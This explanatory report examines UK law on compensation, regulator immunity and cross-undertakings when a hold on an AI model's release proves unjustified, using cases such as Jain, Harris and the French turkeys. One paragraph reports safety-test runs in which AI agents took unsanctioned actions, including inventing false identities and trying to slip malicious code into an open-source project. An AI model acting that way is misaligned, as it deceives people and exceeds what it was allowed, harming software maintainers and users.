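# Who pays when a UK hold on an AI model's release proves unjustified: regulator immunity, cross-undertakings and compensation

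## What is a hold on an AI release, and when is it wrongful?

A hold is a legally binding order that delays or suspends the release of an AI model in the UK. Release can mean opening the model to the public through an app, selling access to it through a cloud company, or publishing its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download and run it. As of December 2026, no UK public body has a general power to order a hold. A parliamentary committee and a leading research institute want that to change, but any body with such a power will sooner or later stop a model that turns out to be safe, or stop one in a way the law does not allow. By the time this becomes clear, the developer has lost weeks of sales and its customers have gone without a product they had planned around. That loss falls on the companies themselves or on the public body, which in practice means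 the taxpayer.

There is no case law on holding an AI release because no power to do so exists, so the answer has to come from fields where public bodies already stop products and businesses: medicines, food, finance, energy, care homes and planning. None of these is a perfect guide. Food, for instance, spoils during a wrongful ban, while a model released four weeks late still works, even if a rival may have overtaken it.

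### Two routes to a hold

A public body can stop a release by its own order, or it can ask a court for one.

Before a regulator or minister can make the order without going to court, Parliament must pass an Act that lets them forbid a release under certain conditions. The regulator or minister then decides that those conditions are met and sends the developer a notice, which is binding once it takes effect. No judge looks at the evidence beforehand. A developer that disagrees can appeal, if the Act allows it, or ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The developer normally has to obey the notice in the meantime.

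The government asked Parliament for a similar power in August 2026. Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors such as energy, water, transport and health to stop buying from a particular supplier. The minister could also restrict how they use its products, or make them disable or remove installed equipment. Ministers would not have to send the supplier a copy of the order. These orders would apply to customers rather than to releases, and they rest on national security, but an AI developer targeted by one would still lose UK sales.

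The court route runs through an interim injunction (in Scotland, an interim interdict), a temporary order that a judge makes before deciding the dispute. The public body argues that the company is breaking the law or is about to, and asks the judge to stop the release until a full hearing. Because the judge has to decide quickly on incomplete evidence and may get it wrong, the court normally asks whoever wants the injunction for a cross-undertaking in damages, a promise to pay for the other side's losses if the order proves unjustified. Courts have often excused public bodies from giving one, but the question of payment at least comes up before the hold begins. When the body makes the order itself, the question doesn't come up at that stage unless the Act requires it, so two delays of the same length, for the same reason, could leave the developer in quite different positions.

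An injunction also needs a legal duty to enforce, so a judge will not stop a product merely because an official thinks it is dangerous. No UK Act makes it unlawful, in general, to release a model that has failed a safety test. For most models, an injunction is therefore also unavailable until Parliament creates such a duty.

The public body that evaluates models (the testing body) may only advise the regulator or minister who orders the hold. This complicates any later claim, because the testing body may have made the scientific error while someone else is legally responsible for the order. A developer that postpones a launch because officials asked it to is not under a hold. It has no order to challenge, and it will struggle to blame anyone else for a delay it agreed to.

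### A model held for four weeks

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in the UK on Monday 1 March. The testing body has had a copy for two weeks, and in its tests the model broke into a simulated company network without help. On the Friday before launch, the body orders a hold. Four weeks later it clears the model, and the release goes ahead. These facts fit three quite different explanations.

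In one case, the hold was justified. The tests had found a real danger, the developer spent March building better safeguards, and the body cleared the model because the safeguards worked. The developer lost four weeks of sales, but the model was not yet fit to sell.

In another, the hold was lawful but mistaken. The body had the power, followed the procedure and drew a reasonable conclusion from what it knew in February. Further testing then showed that the hold had been unnecessary, because the break-in depended on conditions that no customer would ever meet and the version on sale was safe.

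An official with the power to order a hold could reasonably act on a safety test result and still turn out to be wrong, because safety tests often remove protections on purpose. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes 122 test runs that the UK's AI Security Institute carried out in late July 2026. The Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs, 17 by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented false online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. But the Institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking requests to measure the most the models could do, so the results are limited evidence of how the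 models behave in ordinary use.

In the last story the hold was unlawful. Perhaps the Act covered only models above a certain size and this one fell below it, so that the body had no power to act. Or it had the power but used it badly: it refused to hear the developer's side, applied the wrong legal test, or reached a conclusion that no reasonable body could have reached. (Both the mistaken and the unlawful hold count as wrongful holds.)

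Whether a developer can claim money depends mostly on which of these accounts is true. A developer has no grievance if the hold was justified. A mistaken hold gives it a legitimate grievance but usually no legal claim, because a court on judicial review asks whether the body had the power and used it properly, given what it knew at the time, not whether events proved it right. The developer therefore bears the loss unless somebody gave a court a cross-undertaking to cover it or an Act provides no-fault compensation. The state owes no-fault compensation because the hold proved unnecessary, whether or not anyone was careless.

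A court can quash an unlawful hold, but in UK law a public body does not owe damages just because it acted unlawfully. The developer needs a further ground. It might try to prove negligence, or misfeasance in public office, the civil wrong of knowingly or recklessly abusing public power. Or it might rely on Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights (A1P1), which protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions. Each ground has its own hurdles, and a statutory immunity, which shields a public body and its staff from claims for damages, can block some of them altogether. Quashing may be of very little use here, because a contested judicial review often takes months and this hold lasted four weeks. By the time of the hearing, the model is already on sale, so only compensation would help the developer.

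The categories can also overlap. Suppose the body refused the developer a hearing, which made the hold unlawful, but the model really was dangerous. A court working out damages would ask what would have happened had the body acted properly. If it would have heard the developer and still ordered the same four-week hold, the unlawfulness caused the developer little or no loss.

It is also hard to prove that a hold was mistaken, because no document establishes this in the way a judgment establishes that a hold was unlawful. The model's later clearance is poor evidence of a mistake. The body may have cleared the model because it was always safe or because the developer had just fixed it, and both parties have an interest in which explanation is accepted. Any scheme that pays for mistaken holds would have to specify who decides whether a hold was mistaken and on what evidence.

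### Who loses

The developer is the obvious loser. It forgoes four weeks of UK revenue, and some customers who would have signed up in March may sign with a rival and stay there. That part of the loss is a gain to the rival, so the developer's loss can be larger than the country's. The developer is also likely to be foreign. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, observes that firms based in the United States and China build the majority of the most advanced models. Compensation would therefore often mean UK taxpayers paying an American company, which seems unlikely to be popular even if the claim is just.

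A hold also affects UK customers. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), British organisations increasingly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services instead of building it, so a hold on one model can reach firms in many industries at once. It may also weaken their security. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) gives the example of a security flaw that came to light in October 2026 through OpenAI's tools. The flaw was in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate runs on 70% of websites. A British security team that has to wait four weeks for the newest model may find such flaws later than attackers elsewhere do, although if the hold was justified, the wait also kept the model from some attackers.

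Cloud resellers host the developer's model and charge these customers to use it, and they may have promised them a start date. A hold costs the resellers their margin and may put them in breach of contract, even though the order is not addressed to them.

A hold can also harm members of the public, such as a patient whose hospital gets a better diagnostic tool a month late, or a pupil who would have had a better tutor. Their combined losses could be the largest of any group's, or close to nothing if existing models are nearly as good. Hardly anyone in this group could prove a loss, let alone find a legal basis for recovering it. In general, the less directly the order affects someone, the weaker their claim, and a rule that compensates only developers would leave most of the people on this list no better off.

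### The UK position in December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests models by agreement with the companies that make them but has no power to hold a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says it "is not a regulator". Even so, eWeek reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all given the Institute their recent core models before release. The Institute's funding is £80 million a year, which matters to any proposal that it pay claims from its own budget.

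Access by agreement can also end with little warning. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the Institute before release, then changed its mind, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

In January 2026 the government was asked in Parliament what it could do to delay or prohibit the release of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, if the Institute judged that it posed a serious risk of helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Narayan's answer of 14 January, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that the government prefers to regulate AI at the point of use and that laws for particular sectors give it powers against serious risks. The examples were the Procurement Act 2023, which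 can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and legislation on chemical and biological incidents. The Procurement Act can stop the state from buying a model, but Narayan named no power that can stop a company from releasing one.

Pressure to fill the enforcement gap grew over the year. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identified harms (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). By September members of the House of Lords were asking for emergency "kill switch" powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026).

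The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further on 18 November, listing ten gaps in the UK's arrangements and making recommendations on each. The seventh gap is the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when a company's own safety assessment differs from the public one, which is when a testing body would want a hold. It also thinks that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide what risk is acceptable. On that view, testers would supply the evidence for the government's decision.

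The government's position is hard to pin down. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent verification, and AI for good. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, published the exchange as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham read out a letter in which the AI Security Institute said it believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. If testers this uncertain had the power to hold releases, some of their holds would be mistaken.

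Less than a week later, on 6 December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026), the reasoning is that no country could pass such a law alone, and one that tried might lose access to frontier models. Officials reportedly also fear that the Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

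Reynolds's worry deserves some weight, because a developer that fears a hold can launch elsewhere first. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction, though companies may have commercial reasons too. Customers lose from these delays much as they would from a hold, but nobody owes compensation because no public body ordered the delays.

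The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill comes closest to creating new powers over developers. On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment which, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, aims to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith, who opposes the clause, says it gives broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require them to run tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. It would reach developers anywhere in the world through their customers, because the developer of a model that an energy company or data centre relies on could count as a critical supplier. Inspection and testing are not a hold, but a company facing sanctions over an unfinished test might well delay its launch. In late October the Bill was still before Parliament, at the last stage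 for substantive amendments. The government plans secondary legislation and an industry consultation afterwards, so Royal Assent alone would not settle what developers have to do.

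## Can a developer sue a public body for a careless decision?

Usually not with success. Even a developer that can prove officials were careless will rarely win back its lost sales.

Damages normally require a civil wrong against the particular claimant, and an unlawful decision does not become such a wrong just because it was careless. Roderick Bagshaw writes in his Oxford teaching notes that English law has no claim for negligent breach of a statutory duty. Claimants have had trouble even under European law, which sometimes required states to pay for their breaches. In *Regina v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food ex parte Lay* (1995), the ministry had misread the law and so restricted the claimants' rights to milk quota. They got no damages because the ministry had acted in good faith and the provision was unclear.

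After a mistaken hold, the loss generally stays where it falls, because Parliament authorised such orders knowing that they cost businesses money.

A developer that wants damages for carelessness therefore has to sue in negligence and show that the public body owed it a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm it. Many claims against regulators fail at this stage, before a judge considers how careless the officials were.

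### The Jains' nursing home

The leading authority is *Jain and another v Trent Strategic Health Authority* (2009), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Mr and Mrs Jain had run a nursing home in Nottingham for nine years. On 1 October 1998 the local health authority, without telling them, asked a magistrate to cancel the home's registration immediately. The magistrate could do so if there would otherwise be a serious risk to the patients' life, health or wellbeing, and made the order. Sandland's *Policing Care in the House of Lords* recounts that the home closed within 24 hours and its 33 residents had to leave. All of them had mental health problems, and their average age was above 80.

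The Jains could appeal to a tribunal, but they could not suspend the order in the meantime or speed up the hearing. The quickest possible appeal took six weeks, and theirs took more than four months. The tribunal heard the case in February 1999 and found for the Jains without needing to hear their evidence. According to Lord Scott's leading speech in the House of Lords, the tribunal found that the authority had given the magistrate irrelevant and prejudicial information, hinted at abuse without evidence to support a charge, and wrongly suggested that the Jains had broken regulations. Building work at the home had worried the authority, but the tribunal found no evidence that the dust endangered anyone. Some of the authority's other complaints had substance, but none justified immediate closure. The tribunal saw no justification for the failure to warn the Jains, but it accepted that the officials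 had shown "no bad faith".

By then the business could not be saved. With no income, the Jains fell behind on their payments. The bank foreclosed on the nursing home and their own house, and sold both at forced-sale prices.

The Jains sued for negligence and won on duty of care in the High Court, where the judge thought that the harm was obvious and that imposing a duty would be fair. Warner reports in *Do thy duty* that the Court of Appeal reversed that decision by two to one, with Lord Justice Jacob dissenting. In January 2009 all five law lords agreed that the authority had owed the Jains no duty.

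Law Gazette's *Negligence* summarises the law lords' two reasons. First, Parliament had created the power to protect residents, whose interests might conflict with those of the owners. If officials also had to take care of the owners' finances, they might hesitate to use the power when residents needed it. Second, the authority had gone to court, and a party to litigation generally owes its opponent no duty of care because the court and its rules are supposed to provide the protection. In this case they had given the owners very little protection, and the law lords wanted better safeguards, including a power to require a cross-undertaking in damages.

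None of the judges seems to have liked the result. In *Trent Strategic Health Authority v Jain and Another*, Baroness Hale called it "a serious injustice here which deserved a remedy" and regretted that the law of negligence did not provide one. The Human Rights Act 1998 might have, but it was not yet in force when the home closed.

The Jains then took the UK to the European Court of Human Rights, complaining among other things of a breach of A1P1. According to *Jain v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the government settled, agreeing to pay them £733,500 for their losses, distress and legal costs. It also agreed to pay £120,926.25 towards the health authority's legal costs, which the Jains had claimed as part of their loss. The court approved the settlement in March 2010 without ruling on whether the UK had broken the Convention. The Jains were compensated more than eleven years after the closure,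 but the settlement did not change the law of negligence.

### The inspector and the bungee crane

When a regulator orders a hold itself, there is no litigation, so the law lords' point about opponents in court would not apply. But the argument from the purpose of the power can be enough on its own to defeat a claim. The Court of Appeal had already used it in 1998 in *Harris v Evans*, one of the decisions Lord Scott relied on.

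John Harris ran a bungee-jumping business from a mobile crane. In 1993 an inspector from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, examined the crane and advised local councils that nobody should use it until it was certified for bungee jumping. According to LawTeacher's *Harris v Evans* (2018), a council served two notices requiring improvements. Harris made most of them, but certification was impracticable, and the council then prohibited use of the crane, which effectively shut the business. The Secretary of State for Employment later wrote that the inspector's advice contradicted the Executive's own policy, and the council withdrew its notices.

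Harris sued, but the Court of Appeal struck out the negligence claim before trial, so no court decided whether the inspector had been careless. The judges held that inspectors work to protect the public and owe business owners no duty to avoid causing them financial loss. They reasoned that inspectors who feared a claim might delay safety decisions until they had finished every inquiry. They added that Parliament must have expected safety notices to cost businesses money, and had given owners a right of appeal to limit the damage.

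This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI developers because the inspector only gave advice and other people issued the orders. A hold would work the same way if a testing body reported to a minister. The right of appeal may also protect a developer less than the judges in *Harris* supposed, because a four-week hold would end before even the fastest appeal open to the Jains could have been heard.

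### Newer cases change the reasons more than the result

Both decisions rest partly on a prediction that liability would make officials timid. The Supreme Court has become much less willing to decide cases on that basis. A later section of this report discusses whether the prediction is true.

In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), two police officers were trying to arrest a suspected drug dealer in Huddersfield, and in the struggle the men knocked over a 76-year-old passer-by. All five judges rejected the police's argument that they owed no duty of care for harm they caused while fighting crime. Eisler (2018), in *Robinson v. Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police, 2018 UKSC 4*, reads the leading opinion as applying the same test to public authorities as to everyone else. The court also rejected the idea that judges should ask in every negligence case whether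 a duty would be "fair, just and reasonable", the question under which courts had considered many of the policy arguments.

A year later, in *Poole Borough Council v GN*, two children claimed that the council should have removed them from their mother's care. In the 1995 case *X v Bedfordshire*, the House of Lords had rejected similar claims partly because liability might make social workers defensive in their decisions. The Supreme Court said that *X* was no longer good law to the extent that it ruled out a duty on grounds of public policy. Solicitors Journal's *Public authorities and the assumption of a duty of care* connects this to a long-running academic complaint that judges had relied on such policy arguments without empirical evidence. The children still lost, because the council's statutory functions did not by themselves give it a duty of care, and it had done nothing from which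 a court could infer that it had taken on responsibility for protecting them.

A developer could argue that these cases undermine *Jain* and *Harris*. If public bodies face the ordinary rules, and judges can no longer rely on the fear that liability will make officials timid, then an authority that carelessly destroys a business should pay for it. A hold is an act by the public body, like the arrest in *Robinson*, whereas the complaint in *Poole* was about a failure to act.

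I don't think this argument gets the developer very far, because the ordinary rules are themselves unhelpful.

*Robinson* concerned personal injury (1 Crown Office Row, *Duncan Fairgrieve appears in the Supreme Court for the claimant*, 2018). A four-week hold causes only financial loss, which private parties seldom have a duty to avoid causing each other. For example, a builder who carelessly cuts the electricity company's cable is not generally liable for the profits a nearby factory loses while production is stopped. If a court treated the regulator like the builder, the developer would recover nothing.

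The main exception comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, a 1964 case about a bank's reference. People with special knowledge can owe a duty of care over financial loss if they take responsibility for what they tell someone, knowing that the person will rely on it. The Supreme Court kept this exception narrow in *Steel v NRAM*. It held that a solicitor who had carelessly misinformed the bank on the other side of a transaction owed the bank no duty, because the bank should have checked.

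A court hearing the Jains' case today would probably still reject their negligence claim, but with less emphasis on the risk of inhibiting officials. It could hold that the authority never took responsibility for the owners' finances, and that a duty to them would conflict with an Act meant to protect residents. Lower courts must follow *Jain* anyway until the Supreme Court departs from it. LawTeacher, a resource for students, still described *Harris* as good law in March 2026.

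### When officials go outside the statute

One couple did win damages from a regulator for carelessness, in the Court of Appeal case *Welton & Anor v North Cornwall District Council* (1996). In October 1990 a council food hygiene officer visited their guest house in Port Isaac unannounced, gave them a list of 13 requirements and threatened to close them down if they did not comply. They had to build an extension for the laundry and replace a slate floor in superb condition. The officer returned at least four or five times to check on the work, but never put the demands in writing. The trial judge found that 90% of the work was legally unnecessary, and the council had to pay £34,000.

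The judges accepted that a council that carelessly serves a formal notice or seeks a closure order will often owe the business no duty of care. But this officer had bypassed the formal procedure, and the owners had relied on what the officer told them. Oddly, the council might well have escaped liability if the officer had made the same bad demands in a formal notice. Lord Justice Ward stressed that the facts were exceptional, so *Welton* is a weak basis for a general rule.

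It could still matter for AI, where much of the contact between testers and developers is informal. An official might go beyond asking for a delay by insisting on an unnecessary rebuild of the model's safeguards, threatening a hold and supervising the work. The developer could then have a real case, at least for the cost of the rebuild.

### Misfeasance in public office

When officials knowingly abuse their power, the developer does not need a duty of care. The modern rules come from the House of Lords' *Three Rivers District Council v Governor and Company of the Bank* (2001) and an earlier ruling in the same case. More than 6,000 depositors had sued the Bank of England over the collapse of BCCI, a bank that it had licensed in 1980 and that senior staff had used for fraud on a vast scale. They claimed about £550 million. Their complaint was that the regulator had been too lenient, but the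 same rules apply to one that is too strict. A claimant has to prove that:

1. The defendant held public office and was exercising public power. Ministries and councils can be defendants as well as individual officials.
2. The act was unlawful, either because the official had no power to do it or because the official used a real power for an improper purpose.
3. The official acted in bad faith. This can mean setting out to injure the claimant, which lawyers call targeted malice. It can also mean knowing that the act was unlawful, or suspecting as much and not caring.
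4. If there was no targeted malice, the official knew that the act would probably injure the claimant or people in the claimant's position, or did not care whether it would.
5. The act caused the claimant real damage, such as lost money.

Bad faith is normally the hardest of these to prove. An official who honestly but wrongly believes that an order is lawful has not committed misfeasance, however foolish the belief. In *Hilda Amoo-Gottfried v Legal Aid Board (No 1 Regional Committee)* (2000), the claim failed because the test was what the committee honestly believed, not whether it was right about the law. But a good motive does not protect an official who knows they have no power to make the order. An official who sincerely thinks a model is dangerous but knows that the Act does not cover it risks a claim.

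In 2001 the law lords let the depositors' case go to trial but warned that courts should not infer misfeasance lightly. The trial began in 2004, and the liquidators abandoned the case in November 2005. In a 2016 case, a company that made a powder for stabilising soil under roads sued a Welsh council and the engineer who dealt with approvals. The judge rejected the claim, as Local Government Lawyer reports in *Judge rejects misfeasance in public office claim against council and employee*. Dobson (2026), in *Ain’t misbehavin’?*, describes another failed claim, against the tax authority.

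### The French turkeys

The best-known claim that led to a payment arose from a ban on French turkeys. Until August 1981, French producers had a growing trade in Britain under a general import licence. Then the Ministry of Agriculture changed its policy on Newcastle disease, a contagious viral disease of poultry, from vaccination to slaughter. Vaccinated birds can still carry the virus, so the ministry stopped imports from countries that vaccinated, including France. The new licence covered only Denmark and Ireland.

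The producers suspected that the ban's real purpose was to protect British farmers. In July 1982 the European Court of Justice held that the UK had broken European trade law, and said some facts suggested the ban's "real aim" was commercial. Imports resumed that November. By then the producers had lost more than a year's trade, including the 1981 Christmas season, according to the appeal judgment *Bourgoin S.A. v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1985).

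In *Bourgoin SA v Minister of Agriculture Fisheries and Food*, the ministry argued that misfeasance required an intention to harm the producers who had sued it. The trial judge rejected this, holding that a claimant can sue when an official knowingly exceeds their powers in order to benefit someone else and the claimant foreseeably suffers. The Court of Appeal agreed that the producers did not have to prove targeted malice.

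The case settled before a full trial, so no English court found that the minister had acted in bad faith. On 22 July 1986 the agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, told Parliament that the settlement was about £3.5 million, covering damages, interest and costs (Hansard, 1986). The Independent later reported a second-hand claim that a Conservative politician had told friends the health scare was a ruse to make people buy British. The producers had an advantage that most claimants lack, because an international court had already cast doubt on the official explanation.

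### Back to the four-week hold

Suppose the model in the running example got into the simulated network only because the testers had left a working password in one of its files. An hour spent checking the logs would have revealed this, but nobody checked, and the developer lost all of March.

If the testing body ordered the hold itself, *Harris* is the obvious defence to a negligence claim. The body was using a power that Parliament gave it to protect the public, and it assumed no responsibility for the developer's revenue. Its failure to read the logs might help the developer get the hold quashed, but would probably not entitle the developer to damages. An express immunity like the Financial Conduct Authority's would therefore bar fewer viable claims than it first appears to. The developer might also have a human rights claim, which would have its own limits.

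Misfeasance would also fail on these facts, since everyone believed the test result. The claim would become serious if the developer obtained an email in which an official admitted that the model was too small for the Act to cover but proposed to hold it anyway. The official would have known that the Act gave no power to hold the model and that a cancelled launch would cost the developer money. If the email also showed that the real aim was to give a British rival time to catch up, the claim would closely resemble the turkey case.

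Suppose the testing body only wrote the report, and a minister ordered the hold. A misfeasance claim fails against the minister, who honestly relied on the experts, and against the testers, who were careless but honest. Although both contributed to the hold, the developer cannot establish bad faith by combining the testers' mistake with the minister's order.

The remaining claim is negligence against the testers, which is at least arguable. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2001), the House of Lords held that an educational psychologist working for a council could owe a duty of care to a child whose dyslexia went undiagnosed. Browne Jacobson's *Negligence in performance of statutory functions* (2019) explains that the psychologist had taken responsibility for professional advice that the parents would foreseeably rely on. But it is the minister who relies on the testers' report, not the AI developer,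 who thinks the report is wrong.

*Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1995) is a closer analogy. The House of Lords held that an employer could be liable to a former employee for a careless reference, and a test report can harm its subject in much the same way. However, the employer had an existing relationship with the employee, while a testing body with compulsory powers works for the public. A court would probably follow *Harris*, where an official also gave a damaging opinion to another authority and the business owner lost.

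The developer's chances might improve if it had handed over the model voluntarily, as companies now do with the AI Security Institute. If the testing agreement included a promise to take reasonable care, the developer might be able to sue for breach of contract without having to establish a duty in negligence. But the agreement could also exclude liability for mistakes. Developers and the Institute negotiate before testing starts, so the terms on liability could matter more to the developer than any of the cases above.

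## What does statutory immunity like the FCA's add?

Parliament can decide liability in advance by writing an immunity into the Act that gives a regulator its powers. The obvious model for an AI statute is the immunity of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates about 35,500 financial firms and can change or cancel a firm's permission to do business. Most negligence claims over a hold would fail anyway, so an immunity like this mainly removes the few that might succeed and makes the rest cheaper to defeat.

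### Paragraph 25, clause by clause

Paragraph 25 of *Schedule 1ZA The Financial Conduct Authority*, part of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, protects the FCA itself and anyone who is, or is acting as, one of its members, officers or staff. It also covers anyone vicariously liable for those people (legally responsible for their conduct, usually as an employer), which could include an accountancy firm that lends an employee to the FCA. A testing body that borrowed researchers from universities would want the same wording, although a company that ran tests for it under contract might not be covered.

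None of these people has to pay damages for an act or omission in carrying out the FCA's functions, or in the "purported discharge" of them. The immunity therefore covers a regulator that wrongly stops a business as well as one that fails to stop a fraud. It would also apply if an official ordered a hold because they honestly but wrongly believed that a model was large enough for the Act to cover. The hold would be unlawful because the official had no power to order it, but the official would have been purporting to use such a power.

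The immunity also covers more than negligence. Paragraph 25 excludes liability in "damages", whatever the legal basis of the claim, and has no exception for contracts. If a testing body with this immunity promised in a testing agreement to take reasonable care and broke that promise, it could argue that the testing was one of its functions and that it therefore owed no damages. A developer would be wise to settle this point before handing over a model.

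The immunity covers only the FCA's functions, so Parliament has had to extend it as the FCA's work has grown. One sub-paragraph adds the regulation of payment systems and the economic crime levy. Another deals with work for other regulators. According to the explanatory notes to the *Financial Services Act 2012* (2012), the FCA and its staff keep their protection when the Bank of England or the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, appoints them to investigate. An AI Act that split the work between a testing body and a minister would likewise need to specify whom the immunity covers, because immunity for whoever orders the hold would not automatically protect whoever wrote the test report.

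The immunity has two exceptions. One applies if the act or omission "is shown to have been in bad faith". The claimant has to prove bad faith and also needs a recognised legal claim, normally misfeasance in public office.

The other exception covers breaches of section 6(1) of the Human Rights Act 1998, which makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with a Convention right. Paragraph 25 does not prevent a court from awarding damages for such a breach. The exception allows only the human rights award, so a developer that proved a breach of A1P1 could not also recover damages for negligence over the same hold.

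### The claims it stops

In the running example, the developer's negligence claim over the unchecked logs was weak but arguable. An arguable claim can last for years, while the testing body searches its emails, pays lawyers and prepares its staff to give evidence. An immunity like paragraph 25 would end the claim without a judge having to consider whether the testers owed the developer a duty of care, unless the developer alleged bad faith or a human rights breach.

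An immunity like the FCA's stops ordinary claims early, but it may make the remaining ones more hostile because it gives claimants a reason to allege bad faith. The depositors who sued the Bank of England over BCCI could not win by proving carelessness, because an earlier banking Act gave the Bank a similar immunity. They sued for misfeasance instead and accused officials of dishonesty.

Paragraph 25 also gives individual officials the same protection as the institution. In *Harris v Evans*, the bungee crane case, Harris sued the inspector personally. A public employer would usually pay any damages, but being a named defendant for several years is unpleasant for officials even if they pay nothing.

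The immunity also bars claims that the ordinary law allows. The guest house owners in Port Isaac won because the hygiene officer had bypassed the formal procedure. With an immunity like the FCA's, the council could have replied that the officer was at least purporting to enforce food law, and the owners would have had to prove bad faith.

Finally, an immunity protects the regulator from changes in the case law. If the Supreme Court departed from *Jain*, a regulator without immunity would face claims that fail today, but paragraph 25 would still block such claims against the FCA until Parliament repealed it.

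The financial regulators justified the exemption in a July 2023 policy statement, the FCA's *Complaints against the Regulators* (2023). They said it lets them work "robustly and effectively", without the distraction of damages claims that might influence how they pursue their objectives. A later section examines the evidence on whether liability changes how regulators behave.

Paragraph 25 bars only damages, so a firm can still seek judicial review to have an unlawful decision quashed, or use any right of appeal the Act gives it. The immunity also matters when the regulator seeks an injunction, because the Supreme Court took it into account in *Sinaloa Gold*, a case on cross-undertakings. A firm that wants money without proving bad faith or a human rights breach can only make a complaint.

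### Complaining instead of suing

Parliament paired the immunity with a complaints scheme, which has existed since September 2001. Under section 87 of the *Financial Services Act 2012*, the scheme must let an independent investigator recommend that the regulator pay compensation. The Treasury appoints this investigator, who is called the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner. Rachel Kent holds the post.

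The scheme's rules, which the regulators published in November 2023, let anyone directly affected, including regulated firms, complain about a mistake, lack of care, unreasonable delay or bias. The scheme therefore covers much of the conduct for which nobody can sue the regulators. Complainants have 12 months from learning of the problem to complain. The regulator investigates first and aims to finish within eight weeks, and a complainant who is unhappy with the result can go to the Commissioner.

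The regulators can refuse a complaint that a tribunal or court would handle better, and can postpone one while their own action against the firm continues. Both rules would cause difficulty for a developer under a hold, and the second might delay its complaint until the hold was over.

The scheme's rules describe payments as discretionary and likely to be "modest" because the regulators are immune from damages, the scheme is not equipped to resolve complicated questions of causation, and the money comes from fees on the financial industry. Payments for distress and inconvenience start at up to £100 for minor cases and exceed £2,500 only in exceptional ones, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Regulators Publish Revised Complaints Scheme* (2023).

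To be compensated for financial loss, a complainant needs documents proving the loss. There must also have been a clear and significant failure by the regulator, and the regulator must have been the sole or primary cause of the loss. Even then, the payment is unlikely to cover the full amount. The regulators had proposed a normal limit of £10,000, but they dropped it after a consultation that drew 411 responses, many of them hostile to the limit.

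Most complaints fail the condition about causation because they come from people who lost money to a badly run or dishonest firm, and the firm is then the main cause of the loss. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) describes a case in which the Commissioner found serious failings in the FCA's supervision of a firm and recommended that the FCA contribute towards a complainant's financial loss. The FCA accepted the findings but refused to contribute, because it had not been the sole or primary cause. It instead paid £500 for the effect on the complainant. The FCA was entitled to refuse because the Commissioner's recommendations are not binding.

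In the year to March 2026, the Commissioner recorded the outcome of 210 allegations against the FCA and upheld 24. She made seven recommendations on compensation, and the FCA accepted six, all of which increased payments for delays or failures in handling complaints. As an indication of scale, the FCA agreed to raise one payment to £150 in a response published that May (FCA, 2026).

These figures need care because the Commissioner counts an allegation once even if dozens of people make it together, and a low success rate could mean that the FCA had usually behaved reasonably. *The Financial Conduct Authority's response to the Complaints Commissioner's Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) points out that the Commissioner fully agreed with the FCA's decision in 89% of standard complaints. The figure for group complaints was only 7%, largely because of two big cases. The Commissioner says the FCA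 rejected three of her 34 recommendations, while the FCA says it rejected two.

Few of the complaints resemble a dispute over a hold. Only 40 of the 531 FCA complaints and enquiries that the Commissioner closed came from financial advisers or small businesses, and firms complained mostly about matters such as annual fees and late-submission charges. The nearest case concerned GAP insurance, which covers the difference between what a car is worth when it is written off and what its owner paid or still owes. Four people complained after the FCA's intervention left consumers unable to buy it for a time. The Commissioner did not uphold the complaint, because the FCA had weighed fair value for customers against the functioning of the market. Her test is whether the regulator acted reasonably given the information available at the time, so a complaint about a hold that was lawful but mistaken would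 probably fail too.

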